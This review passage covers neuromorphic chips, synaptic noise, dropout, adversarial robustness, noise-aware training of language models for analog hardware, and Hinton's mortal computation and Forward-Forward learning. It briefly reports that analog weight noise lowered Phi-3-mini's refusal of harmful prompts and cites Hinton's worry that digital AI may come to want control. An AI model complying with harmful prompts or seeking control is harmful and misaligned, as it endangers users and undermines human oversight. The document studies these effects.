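The twofold advantage over the Jetson also calls for caution. The Loihi figures are estimates from a preliminary implementation. The transformers used 16-bit numbers, while Loihi used 8-bit weights, and the Jetson could not run the 370-million-parameter model for a direct comparison. The Jetson was also running a much better model, Qwen. On six multiple-choice tests, where guessing would average about 33%, Qwen scored 51.1%, while the version prepared for Loihi scored 39.8% in a GPU simulation.

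Loihi does better on streaming audio. *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) tested a network that removes noise from audio in real time, with a new piece of sound arriving every 8 milliseconds. Loihi 2 used at most a third of the energy the Jetson did. This network was not a spiking one either. The Jetson ran it with 32-bit numbers, so a better-optimised version might narrow the gap.

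For speech recognition with true spiking networks, the batch size can determine whether Loihi uses less energy than the Jetson. According to *Eventprop training for efficient neuromorphic applications* (2025), the Jetson has to start three small programs at every time step, with a delay of about 10 microseconds each. When it processes one recording at a time, this overhead dominates, so small and large networks use about the same energy. Larger batches spread the overhead across many recordings and reduced the energy per recording by up to a factor of 20, so a tenfold advantage for Loihi at a batch size of one could disappear. A server transcribing stored recordings can use large batches, unlike a hearing aid, which has to process sound as it arrives.

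Some networks run inefficiently on a GPU even in batches. *A Complete Pipeline for deploying SNNs with Synaptic Delays on Loihi 2* (2025) reports tests of spoken-digit recognition using networks whose connections delay spikes by different amounts. The delays increased the Jetson GPU's energy use about sixfold because the waiting spikes filled its fast memory, which required smaller batches.

The largest ratios come from comparisons with unusual baselines. In *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026), Loihi 2 simulated a worm's nervous system up to 1,211 times faster than a Jetson and with less than a thousandth of the energy in the largest test. The Jetson ran NEURON, a general simulator for neuroscience, so the result reflects differences in software as well as hardware. The simulation also involved no AI task.

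*Neuromorphic computing for anomaly detection in a laser powder bed fusion process* (2025) estimates the energy needed per decision to detect faults in metal 3D printing. The estimate was lowest for a GPU, at 0.6 microjoules, followed by 0.82 for Loihi, 17.2 for an ordinary processor and 22 for SpiNNaker 2, a European chip built from many small programmable processors. These figures come from published energy use per operation, not from running the network on each machine, so they are weak evidence about either neuromorphic chip.

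*NeuroBench* (2023) is an attempt by a large group of researchers to set common rules for measurement. One part scores algorithms by hardware-independent properties, such as the number of operations they perform, and the other measures complete systems. Its test on a single Loihi 2 chip is an optimisation problem, in which the chip sets many yes-or-no variables to minimise a given function. The energy figures cover the chip but not the computer attached to it. Common rules would remove many of the discrepancies above, but a good score on this problem is little evidence of how well a chip would recognise images or write text.

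The advantage is therefore most credible for small networks that stay on the chip and process a continuous signal as it arrives. It should be greatest when the signal is sparse. In an event camera, for example, each pixel reports only changes in brightness, so a still scene creates almost no work for the network. *Spike-FlowNet* (2020) used such a camera to estimate motion, and its spiking layers were 25 to 214 times more efficient than ordinary ones, depending on how finely it divided time. That figure again comes from counting operations, and it excludes the network's non-spiking layers. With photographs, the sensor delivers every pixel whether or not anything has changed, so the network has to create the sparsity itself.

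### Learning on the chip

Engineers usually train a network on GPUs and then copy the weights to a neuromorphic chip. The Loihi chip can also update its own weights. Its design suits local rules such as STDP and three-factor rules, but not ordinary backpropagation.

On-chip memory limits the size of a spiking network. The first Loihi has 128 cores, each with 128 kilobytes for synapses, for a total of 16 megabytes. That is enough for about 16 million 8-bit weights if the chip stores nothing else about them.

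*All On-Board* (2026) ran a complete learning task on Loihi 2, including the simulation. The network learned to balance a pole on a moving cart by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the future reward of each action. Compared with an ordinary processor, Loihi drew 600 times less power during training and updated weights 2.8 times faster, so it used over 1,000 times less energy for the same success. A data-centre GPU also used about 1,000 times more energy than Loihi, but it ran standard software that was not matched to Loihi's low-precision arithmetic. The task is tiny, and a GPU would be idle most of the time between simulation steps. The result shows that a low-power device can learn a simple control task by itself, but the energy ratio would probably be much smaller for a network large enough to keep a GPU busy.

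Harder tasks have so far required something closer to backpropagation. Chen and Yang (2026), in *SpikON*, note that most hardware for online learning still uses STDP, despite its poor accuracy. Their accelerator instead sends errors back through the layers at every time step, using the forward weights as backpropagation does. It does not send errors back to earlier time steps, so it does not have to store and replay the whole sequence.

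A device that learns as it goes sees one example at a time, but deep networks usually rescale their activities using averages over a batch. With a batch of one, this method reached only 74.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. An existing method that rescales the weights instead restored accuracy to 92.5% but took much more computation. Chen and Yang replaced it with simpler adjustments to the weights and a learned firing threshold for each time step. Their network reached 92.2%, and training energy on an ordinary GPU fell from about 7.9 to 4.9 joules per image.

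When they also use specialised hardware, Chen and Yang report 11.5 times the energy efficiency of an Apple M4 GPU. The accelerator needs 32-bit multipliers for the backward pass, so training requires the energy-intensive arithmetic that spikes avoid when the network is only making predictions. Training also takes more energy with every added time step, whereas an ordinary network would process each image once. The efficiency figure does not show that training a spiking network uses less energy than training an ordinary one.

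## Unreliable synapses and noise in artificial networks

Saving energy is also a leading explanation for why synapses in the brain fail so often. A spike that reaches a synapse may release a vesicle, a small packet of transmitter, or may have no effect. Rusakov, Savtchenko and Latham (2020), in *Noisy Synaptic Conductance*, put the average probability of release at 20% to 80%, with measurements in living animals towards the low end. *Stochastic Synapses Enable Efficient Brain-Inspired Learning Machines* gives a typical probability of 50%, which may be as low as 10% in living animals.

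Successful releases also vary in size. *Parsing Out the Variability of Transmission at Central Synapses* measured this variation optically and found that the standard deviation of release size averaged about half the mean and reached 0.8 of the mean at some synapses.

Two neurons often share several release sites, which averages out some of the noise. If n vesicles are ready, each releases with probability p and each has an effect of size q, the response has

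mean = npq,  variance = np(1 − p)q²

If a spike can release any of ten vesicles, each with probability 0.1, it releases one on average, but the chance that it releases none is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* cites data from the hippocampus and neocortex in which 30 to 40% of spikes produce no response even with ten release sites.

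The stored strength of a synapse seems to be much more precise than its individual responses. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) examined pairs of synapses that one axon had formed on the same dendrite in the rat hippocampus. Such synapses share the same history of activity, so any difference in size shows how imprecisely the brain sets their strength. The two synapses in each pair were so similar in size that the researchers estimated at least 26 distinguishable strengths, or 4.7 bits per synapse. A neuron would have to average many spikes to use that precision. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* points out that small synapses can disappear within days, so it is also unclear how long one synapse can hold the information.

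### Energy, uncertainty or exploration

A cortical neuron receives about a thousand inputs and seldom fires faster than 100 times a second, so it cannot pass on most of the information that arrives. Releasing transmitter for every spike would therefore waste energy. Rusakov and colleagues cite a calculation by William Levy and Robert Baxter in which the release probability that conveys the most information per release lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the range experimenters observe. In the simulations of *Presynaptic stochasticity*, though, random release failures saved energy only when synapses learned their own release probabilities. With a fixed probability, unreliable synapses used more energy than reliable ones.

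In *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses*, Malkin, O'Donnell and colleagues (2024) calculated how much energy a synapse needs to be more reliable. If a synapse divides the same amount of transmitter among eight times as many vesicles, the variance of its response falls to an eighth. But the vesicles need twice as much membrane, four times as much of the protein scaffold that holds them in place and eight times as many trips by the molecular motors that carry them. A synapse can also become more reliable by raising its release probability, but then it has to pump out more calcium. In each case the energy needed is proportional to σ^(−ρ), where σ is the standard deviation of the response and ρ is 1/2 for calcium, 2/3 for membrane, 4/3 for scaffold and 2 for transport.

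Malkin and colleagues then trained small networks on MNIST by backpropagation. Each weight was drawn at random from a distribution, and training adjusted the distribution's mean and standard deviation to minimise the classification error plus a penalty for reliability. Accuracy fell as noise increased. For the same reliability penalty, networks that could set each synapse's noise separately did considerably better than networks with uniform noise.

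A short calculation shows how the noise should be distributed. If H is the curvature of the loss along one weight, noise raises the average loss by about ½Hσ². Adding the energy cost cσ^(−ρ), where c sets the price of reliability, gives a total that is lowest at

σ = (cρ/H)^(1/(ρ+2))

With ρ = 2, a synapse with 16 times the curvature should have half the noise. Experimenters cannot measure curvature in the brain, but they can test two predictions drawn from the trained networks. Synapses that receive more spikes should be less variable, and less variable synapses should change less during learning. Earlier recordings from the visual cortex show both patterns.

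A rival theory predicts the same patterns. A synapse's ideal strength is always uncertain, and its noise might signal the degree of that uncertainty to the rest of the brain. In this *Bayesian* theory, σ is proportional to 1/√H, so 16 times the curvature means a quarter of the noise instead of half. Malkin and colleagues leave both readings open, because the answer depends on whether other brain areas use the information about uncertainty. The energy explanation needs fewer assumptions, since it works even if no other area uses that information. But its model starts from the assumption that reliability takes a lot of energy and then finds the best allocation, so it does not rule out additional uses for noise.

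Noise could help a neuron detect a weak input that would otherwise never reach its firing threshold. Rusakov and colleagues show that lowering the threshold works better, although a brain that is always learning may never have its thresholds set perfectly. Noise can also make an animal less predictable to opponents and help it explore, as in birdsong. Weight perturbation uses noise to estimate gradients, and noise can also help align feedback weights. None of these plausible benefits explains why so many synapses fail half the time or more.

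### Dropout

Connections in a digital computer do not fail, but engineers have often added failures on purpose. *Dropout*, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2012, switches off each hidden neuron at random during training, often with a probability of one half, and scales up the outputs of the rest to compensate. After training, all the neurons stay on.

In the small worked network, the hidden activities are (0.5, −0.5), the output weights (1, 2) and the target 1. Dropout with a probability of one half doubles the output of any neuron that stays on, which gives four equally likely cases:

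| Active hidden neurons | Output | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both | −1 | 2 |
| First only | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | −2 | 4.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 |

The average output is −0.5, the same as the full network's output without dropout. Training with dropout in effect trains a huge collection of smaller networks that share their weights, and running the full network once replaces averaging their outputs. The two results match exactly here because the output is a simple sum, but they match only approximately in a deep network with nonlinear activation functions. Averaging many different models usually gives better predictions than using one.

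The average loss is 1.75 with dropout and 1.125 without it. The difference of 0.625 equals ½Σⱼ(vⱼhⱼ)², half the sum of the hidden neurons' squared contributions. Dropout thus penalises a network for relying heavily on any one neuron. Splitting a neuron's contribution equally between two identical neurons halves the penalty. The penalty discourages the network from memorising accidental details of the training data.

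Large language models need such protection less because they usually see most of their training text only once. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) found that dropout made a 45-million-parameter language model worse when no text was repeated. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that dropout also worsened prediction, grammar and question answering in single-pass training, and notes a recent trend of leaving it out of large-scale pretraining. It is unclear exactly how common this is, because leading companies no longer publish their full training recipes. Dropout remains a common option for fine-tuning, where training repeats data that are often scarce.

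Dropout helps when a network could memorise its training data but otherwise mostly hinders learning, so its history is poor evidence that noise is a general principle of good learning. Engineers also turn dropout off when training ends, whereas a brain's synapses keep failing.

### Brain-like noise and adversarial images

An *adversarial* image contains small changes chosen to make a network misclassify it. People usually can't see these changes, so some researchers have looked to the visual system for a defence. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), Dapello, Marques and colleagues replaced the first layers of an image network with a model of the primary visual cortex. Their *VOneNet* has fixed filters that respond to edges and stripes, followed by noise that grows with the response, as in real neurons. For example, a neuron that fires four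 spikes on average has a standard deviation of two spikes.

VOneNet resisted attacks better than ordinary networks. According to the review summary from NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, noise provided the greatest benefit, but reviewers had concerns about how the researchers had tested robustness. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024), a survey, reports that noise during training alone helped more than noise during testing alone.

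Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, explain how noise can protect a network against adversarial attacks. With noise, the same picture produces a cloud of responses instead of a single point. A weak attack moves the cloud so little that it still overlaps with the original, so later layers cannot reliably tell the two apart. Wider clouds protect against stronger attacks, but the clouds of different pictures then overlap as well, which lowers accuracy on normal images. Plain Gaussian noise performed about as well as brain-like noise in their ImageNet tests.

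This explanation implies that a strong enough attack will escape the cloud. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, tested VOneNet on CIFAR-10 with attacks of the usual strength, which can change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels. They say that the original comparison used attacks a sixteenth as strong. They also tried a front end made of *wavelets*, standard mathematical filters that nobody had fitted to a brain. *Adversarial training*, the usual defence, trains a network on attacked images. PGD is an attack that follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and AutoAttack is a collection of several attacks. The table gives accuracy in percent:

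| Network | Normal images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VOneNet, brain-like noise | 58.7 | 9.5 | 27.6 |
| VOneNet, no noise | 64.4 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Wavelets, Gaussian noise | 46.1 | 24.8 | 39.9 |
| Wavelets, no noise | 76.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 58.1 | 31.5 | 26.2 |

Without noise, both front ends provide almost no protection against attack. With noise, VOneNet still scores no better under PGD than random guessing, which would get 10% right. AutoAttack is normally the harder test, so the noisy networks' higher scores on it probably mean that the noise interfered with the attack. A network is no more robust than its lowest score under attack, which is 9.5% for VOneNet, 24.8% for the noisy wavelets and 26.2% for adversarial training.

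Most of VOneNet's original gain came from noise and disappeared under attacks of ordinary strength. The results also give little support to copying the details of the cortex, since wavelets with plain noise did much better, though with considerably lower accuracy on unaltered images. All these networks were small, so the ranking could change in larger ones. Two follow-ups, *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) and *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024), removed the noise from their VOneNets. The first tested them on common corruptions, such as blur, which are not designed to fool the network.

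### Training language models for analog chips

On an analog chip, the hardware itself introduces noise. The chip stores each weight as a *conductance*, a measure of how easily current flows through a tiny device. It represents the inputs as voltages, and each device passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance. The currents add up along a shared wire, so the chip can multiply a table of weights by its inputs without moving the weights. However, when the chip adjusts each device towards its target conductance, some error remains, and the conductance then fluctuates and drifts.

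*Noise-aware training* prepares a network for this by adding fresh random errors to its weights in every forward pass:

W′ = W + γ max|W| τ

where τ is a standard Gaussian number, max|W| is the largest weight entering the same output, and γ sets the noise level. The backward pass uses the clean weights. The network thereby learns weights that still work when they are slightly wrong.

In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) applied this to two language models, Phi-3-mini and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, with γ between 0.02 and 0.03. They generated 20 billion tokens with the original model and trained a noisy copy to imitate its predictions, which took about 230 hours on 96 GPUs for Phi-3-mini. They also limited the size of the weights, which helped more than the noise. For example, if the largest weight is 1, a typical weight is 0.05 and the error is 2.5%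 of the largest weight, then the error is half the size of a typical weight. Limiting the largest weight to 0.2 during training shrinks the error to a tenth of a typical weight.

They tested the models in simulation, with errors modelled on measurements from a 64-core chip. The table gives average percentage scores on nine tests. LLM-QAT and SpinQuant are existing methods for preparing a model for 4-bit digital weights.

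| Model and weights | Phi-3-mini | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original, 16-bit digital | 70.0 | 45.5 |
| Original, analog noise | 62.0 | 35.7 |
| Noise-aware, analog noise | 66.2 | 40.9 |
| Noise-aware, 4-bit digital | 66.6 | 41.9 |
| LLM-QAT, 4-bit digital | 65.7 | 40.2 |
| LLM-QAT, analog noise | 60.6 | 37.9 |
| SpinQuant, 4-bit digital | 67.6 | 42.4 |
| SpinQuant, analog noise | 43.7 | 33.0 |

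Noise-aware training recovered about half of the accuracy lost to noise, leaving both models four to five points below their digital originals. The losses were larger on reasoning. Phi-3-mini's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 79.9% to 58.5% with noise, and noise-aware training brought it back to 71.4%. The training also made results more consistent, reducing the standard deviation on GSM8K over ten random draws of the errors from 8.1 points to 1.0. This matters to a manufacturer because every chip has different errors. The noise may also have made Phi-3-mini less likely to refuse harmful prompts. The original model refused 82% of them without noise and 73% with it, while the noise-aware version refused about 81% either way. Llama's refusals did not fall in the same way, and the results varied widely between draws.

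Later work has tried to avoid retraining the whole model. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (Li, Ferro and colleagues, 2026) keeps the analog weights fixed and trains small add-on matrices. Under simulated chip noise, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 76.2% on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, compared with 78.9% for the digital version. With random errors of 6.7%, the level used in training, its score fell to 67.7%. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) addresses a difficulty in training add-ons on the analog devices themselves, which have a limited number of states. Its method saves up small updates until they are large enough to program.

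The effect of noise may also depend on the type of model. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) finds that errors in analog weights hurt diffusion language models less than ordinary ones. An ordinary model fixes each word before producing the next, so an early mistake affects everything after it, whereas a diffusion model refines many words together and can postpone uncertain choices.

Tests on real chips have used much smaller models. *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* ran a language model with 7.1 million distinct analog weights, using about four devices for each. Its average score on seven language tests was 1.8% below the digital version's. The simulated models have hundreds of times as many weights, so their results still need confirmation in hardware.

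### Errors that repeat

Digital chips also give up some accuracy to save energy, by using fewer bits. A 4-bit weight takes a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit one, so fetching it uses less energy, and multiplying it needs a smaller circuit. But it can have only 16 values, and rounding a weight to the nearest one introduces an error.

This error is the same every time and on every chip, so engineers can measure it once, adjust the other weights to compensate, and copy the result to many machines. *Analog AI* points out that analog errors vary both between chips and between repetitions of the same calculation, so a correction for one chip may not work on another. Hinton has proposed that analog machines should each learn their own weights, which requires a different kind of learning rule.

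The table shows how much repeatability matters. SpinQuant fits a model closely to one set of rounding errors, and its Phi-3-mini is the best of the 4-bit versions. That model loses almost 24 points when random errors are added to the same weights. The noise-aware model loses a little accuracy to either kind of error, because it has not adapted to a specific set. Some digital systems also round at random during training so that small updates are preserved on average, but a computer can reproduce this randomness exactly from a stored seed.

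Analog chips are worth the extra trouble only if they save enough energy, since 4-bit digital weights match or slightly beat noisy analog ones. Büchel and colleagues cite an estimate that analog chips could be up to a thousand times more energy-efficient than GPUs for some large models. They warn, however, that making an analog circuit more precise raises its power use and area exponentially, so designers cannot simply remove the noise and keep the savings.

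## Hinton's proposal for computers that cannot be copied

Büchel and colleagues looked for one set of weights that would work on many imperfect analog chips. In a 2022 paper, Geoffrey Hinton proposed instead to let each chip learn weights that suit its own imperfections and to give up on copying them. He called this *mortal computation* because what a device has learned is lost when it breaks. The paper also introduced Forward-Forward, a learning rule meant for such devices.

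### The argument for mortal hardware

Hinton's abstract for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023) summarises the argument, starting from the principle that the same program should run identically on physically different machines. People need this because they tell computers exactly what to do. Guaranteeing it requires chips that are made very precisely and run at fairly high power.

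A computer that learns from examples may not need the guarantee, because nobody writes its instructions. Its designers don't have to know in advance what each component does, provided that training can find settings that work. Manufacturers could then use analog circuits that need very little power, even if the circuits differ from one another.

Backpropagation requires an accurate model of the hardware's components. The gradient for a hidden weight depends on the actual values, in that device, of the output weight above it and the slope f′. If a component's response curve differs from its specification in some unknown way, the formula gives the wrong gradient, and in a deep network such errors can compound. Hinton therefore looked for a learning algorithm that could use the analog properties "without having a good model of those properties".

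The drawback is that the device's weights are useless in any other device, so its knowledge can outlast it only if a new device learns to imitate its outputs. Hinton calls this learning "a slow and painful process".

### Two forward passes

Forward-Forward replaces the forward and backward passes with two forward passes, one on real data and one on made-up data. Each layer has a *goodness* score, usually the sum of its squared activities, and learns to make the score high for real data and low for made-up data. As *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) sets out, the layer's estimate of the probability that an input is real is

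p = σ(Σⱼ yⱼ² − θ)

where yⱼ is the activity of neuron j, θ a threshold and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The layer's loss is −log p for real data and −log(1 − p) for made-up data.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and a threshold of 4. A real image produces activities of (1, 2), so its goodness is 5 and p is 0.73. A made-up image produces (1, 1), with a goodness of 2 and a p of 0.12. If the neurons use the ReLU activation function, raising the weight wⱼᵢ of an active neuron raises the goodness at the rate 2yⱼxᵢ, so gradient descent gives

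Δwⱼᵢ = 2η(1 − p) yⱼ xᵢ for real data,  Δwⱼᵢ = −2ηp yⱼ xᵢ for made-up data

On real data this update is Hebb's rule, scaled by how far the layer is from certainty, and on made-up data it is Hebb's rule in reverse. Each synapse needs only the activities of its two neurons and one number, p, for the whole layer. No error passes between layers and each layer learns from whatever reaches it, so an unknown component between two layers does no harm.

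Each layer also has to rescale its activities to a fixed length before passing them on. Otherwise the next layer could identify real images from their larger activities alone, and would have nothing to learn. In the example, (1, 2) becomes (0.45, 0.89) and (1, 1) becomes (0.71, 0.71), so they now differ only in direction.

Hinton's supervised version writes a label into the image. Real images carry the correct label, and made-up ones carry a wrong label. To classify a new image, the network tries every label and chooses the one with the highest total goodness.

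### Accuracy beside backpropagation

Forward-Forward's first results were close to backpropagation's on easy tasks. *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023) gives Hinton's test error on MNIST as 1.36%, compared with 1.4% for backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, *The Cascaded Forward Algorithm for Neural Network Training* (2023) lists Hinton's error as 41% and the error in its own reproduction as 46%. Backpropagation had errors of 37 to 39% in Hinton's tests, so both methods did badly. Forward-Forward also learns slowly. In *Beyond Backpropagation* (2025), it was slightly more accurate than backpropagation on Fashion-MNIST (89.6% compared with 88.9%) but took about 90 epochs instead of 16.

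The most accurate recent versions have dropped the made-up data. Gong, Staszewski and Xu (2025), in *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding*, calculated goodness separately for different patches of the image and used fixed random weights to turn these scores into a class prediction. Each layer learns to improve its own prediction. Jiang, Al-Hashimi and Xu (2026), in *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning*, trained those output weights, added scores for features that occur together, and combined the predictions of all the layers. The table gives test accuracies in percent. ImageNet-100 is a version of ImageNet with 100 classes.

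| Version and network | Test | Forward-Forward | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gong and colleagues, VGG8 | CIFAR-10 | 90.5 | 91.7 |
| Gong and colleagues, VGG8 | CIFAR-100 | 65.3 | 69.1 |
| Gong and colleagues, VGG8 | ImageNet | 23.0 | 46.2 |
| Jiang and colleagues, VGG8 | CIFAR-100 | 70.8 | 70.2 |
| Jiang and colleagues, VGG-16 | Tiny ImageNet | 50.3 | 54.2 |
| Jiang and colleagues, VGG-16 | ImageNet-100 | 73.0 | 87.6 |

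The gap on full ImageNet is 23 points when both methods train a similar network. It is 50 points in Al Mubasher and Awad's comparison, which uses results from different papers. Gong and colleagues raised their score to 51.6% with a ResNet-18 four times the usual width, but an ordinary ResNet-18 trained by backpropagation reaches 69.8%.

These methods do save memory on a GPU. Jiang and colleagues cut peak memory by 39% at almost the same training speed, mostly because the network no longer had to store every layer's activities. When they let backpropagation run within blocks of four layers, accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose to 84.0%, and the memory saving grew to 48% because fewer layers had to calculate goodness. An engineer who wants to save memory therefore has little reason to insist on strict locality.

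Language modelling is much harder for the original method. In *The Price of Locality*, Wu, Liu and Chen (2026) trained transformers of five sizes, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. The table gives the models' perplexity, where lower is better. In the last column, each layer learns from its own prediction of the correct answer.

| Parameters (millions) | Backpropagation | Forward-Forward | Local predictions |
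|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 | 138 | 516 | 166 |
| 16 | 68 | 313 | 84 |
| 30 | 48 | 275 | 64 |
| 51 | 39 | 256 | 54 |
| 124 | 28 | 258 | 42 |

Forward-Forward stops improving at the largest model size, where its perplexity is nine times backpropagation's. Local predictions do far better, but their perplexity also rises relative to backpropagation's as the models grow, from 1.2 times to 1.5 times.

Wu and colleagues offer two explanations. First, all the layers change at once, so each learns from inputs that keep shifting. Second, with goodness defined as above, the correction for an example points along the layer's own activity. If a cat and a dog produce the same activities in some layer, both get the same correction, which does not help the layer tell them apart. Backpropagation would send back different errors because the two images need different outputs. The proof that activities grow more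 alike with depth assumes random weights, so it does not directly cover trained networks.

Their most useful experiment split a 12-layer image network into blocks and let gradients flow within each block but not between blocks. With one layer per block, the network scored 53.0% on CIFAR-10. Three layers per block raised this to 67.6%, and a single block of all 12 layers reached 78.7%. Ordinary backpropagation scored 85.7%. Stopping gradients between layers accounts for about 26 of the 33 points lost, and the goodness objective accounts for the other seven.

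The gap between Forward-Forward and backpropagation also depends heavily on architecture. In *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (Yousefiramandi, 2026), a standard convolutional network scored 29.9% on CIFAR-10 with Forward-Forward and 90.1% with backpropagation. On an architecture designed for Forward-Forward, the scores were 89.0% and 93.9%, although that network used ordinary gradients within each of its four blocks. Yousefiramandi also corrected a fault in which later blocks learn little because earlier ones have already separated the classes. The later blocks then separated the classes much better by themselves, but overall accuracy changed by less than one point.

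### Copies that pool what they learn

The other half of Hinton's argument favours digital machines. Suppose K copies of a network have identical weights, and copy k computes the gradient gₖ on its own equal share of the data. The average,

(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

is exactly the gradient for all the data together. If every copy applies it, each one learns from everything the others have seen, and all the weights stay identical. Companies routinely train large models this way.

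Mortal devices cannot pool their learning like this, even if they have all mastered the same task. Take two networks with one input, two hidden neurons and a linear activation function. The first has hidden weights (1, 0) and output weights (1, 0), and the second has (0, 1) and (0, 1). Both compute y = x. Averaging their weights makes every weight 0.5, so the resulting network computes y = 0.5x. Analog devices have a further problem, because the same setting has a different effect in each one.

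Imitation also transfers much less information at a time than sharing weights does. A student model imitating a digit classifier gets ten probabilities for each image, whereas digital copies exchange a number for every weight. Büchel and colleagues' analog language models took billions of tokens to train by imitation, even though they started from the original model's weights. According to the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton considers digital copies "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information".

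By May 2023, Hinton had concluded that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge, and may soon be much more intelligent than people. His reasons were that copies of a digital model can pool what they learn and that backpropagation "scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware". He repeated both reasons that November in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023), and added that the most urgent research question in AI is how to ensure that such systems never want to take control.

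The point about pooling is simple arithmetic and hard to dispute. It does not depend on backpropagation, since copies in evolution strategies can pool their results by exchanging random seeds and scores. But pooling only explains how a system can acquire a lot of knowledge, not how well it learns from each example or reasons with what it knows. The point about scaling fits the results above, though a better analog learning rule could overturn it.

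### Gradients through hardware nobody fully understands

Hinton's case for a new learning rule depends on the premise that backpropagation needs a good model of the hardware. *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (Wright, Onodera et al., 2021) had already shown that a rough model can be enough. In the paper's method, *physics-aware training*, the real device performs the forward pass. A computer then calculates the error from the device's measured output and sends it backward through an approximate digital model.

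Suppose a device computes y = 1.2wx + 0.1, but engineers model it as y = wx. The input is 1 and the target is 1. Training on the model alone gives w = 1, at which the device outputs 1.3. With physics-aware training from w = 0.5, the device outputs 0.7, so the measured error is −0.3. The model's slope of 1 gives a gradient of −0.3, while the true gradient is −0.36. With a step size of 0.5, w rises to 0.65 and the output to 0.88. Further steps bring w toward 0.75, where the device outputs exactly 1. This works despite the model's wrong slope because the slope has the right sign and the error comes from the device's measured output.

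The method worked on optical, mechanical and electrical systems. Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Training of Physical Neural Networks*, explain that the estimated gradient only has to roughly align with the true one. As with random feedback, large networks will probably need closer alignment than small ones. One of the more complex systems in their review had 10,000 adjustable parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Building a good enough model of a device gets harder as the device grows, and training is slow if the physical settings can only change slowly.

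Some devices can calculate gradients without a digital model. Light can travel in both directions through the same optical components, so an error sent back as light passes through the same physical weights. This solves the weight transport problem because nobody has to measure or copy the weights. Engineers usually still compute the activation function and its slope digitally, and the optical part must lose very little light or lose it evenly.

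Forward-Forward still partly needs a model, because the update above assumes that each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them. Momeni and colleagues describe a related local method that trained acoustic, microwave and optical devices without the rescaling step, which is hard to build physically. That method still requires a model of how each layer responds to its own settings. Weight perturbation doesn't, but it slows down as the number of weights grows. The review concludes that it is "far from clear" whether local learning can match backpropagation beyond small laboratory demonstrations.

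Hinton's premise is therefore too strong as an argument against backpropagation, but his case for mortal computers still holds. Physics-aware training finds settings for one particular device, and another device would need at least some retraining. It also needs a digital computer for every backward pass, so it best suits devices that are trained once and then run for a long time. A machine that must keep learning on very little power would still need a learning rule it could carry out by itself.

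### How much the chips explain

Hinton's comparison of learning procedures is partly a comparison of hardware. Network designs have diversified much more than training methods. Networks now have many kinds of memory and internal dynamics, but the largest ones all still learn by backpropagation or something close to it. Al Mubasher and Awad partly explain this difference with Hooker's idea of the hardware lottery, in which methods that suit the available chips have an advantage.

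The hardware lottery explains differences in speed better than differences in accuracy. A GPU can simulate a local rule, though inefficiently, so researchers can test how well the rule learns before anyone builds a chip for it. Kerjan and colleagues' ImageNet training was slow because of this inefficiency but nearly as accurate as backpropagation, which is a good argument for trying other hardware. But in Wu and colleagues' language experiments, Forward-Forward did far worse than backpropagation on the same amount of text, and a faster chip would have shortened the training without improving the model.

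There is also an indirect effect, because engineers have tuned architectures to backpropagation. Yousefiramandi reduced a 60-point gap to about five points by changing the architecture, so some of the published gaps probably result as much from the networks as from the learning rules. Nobody has yet shown that better architectures would also close the gap on full ImageNet or in large language models.

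Defenders of backpropagation can argue that its results at scale matter whatever their cause. That argument is decisive for a company choosing how to train a model next year, which has to use existing chips, but much less relevant to deciding what chips to build for the 2030s, because today's results come from today's hardware. Still, anyone funding a new chip will want evidence that its learning rule scales, and so far only methods that carry errors between layers have come close to backpropagation on ImageNet.

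### Borrowing something other than the learning rule

Many researchers who want AI to learn from neuroscience do not ask it to give up backpropagation. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zador, Richards and colleagues called for investment in research that combines the two fields. The 27 signatories included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two pioneers of deep learning, and Timothy Lillicrap, who helped to invent feedback alignment. They proposed an *embodied Turing test*, which would judge artificial animals by how well they match the behaviour of real ones. This sets a goal for the finished system without specifying how to train it.

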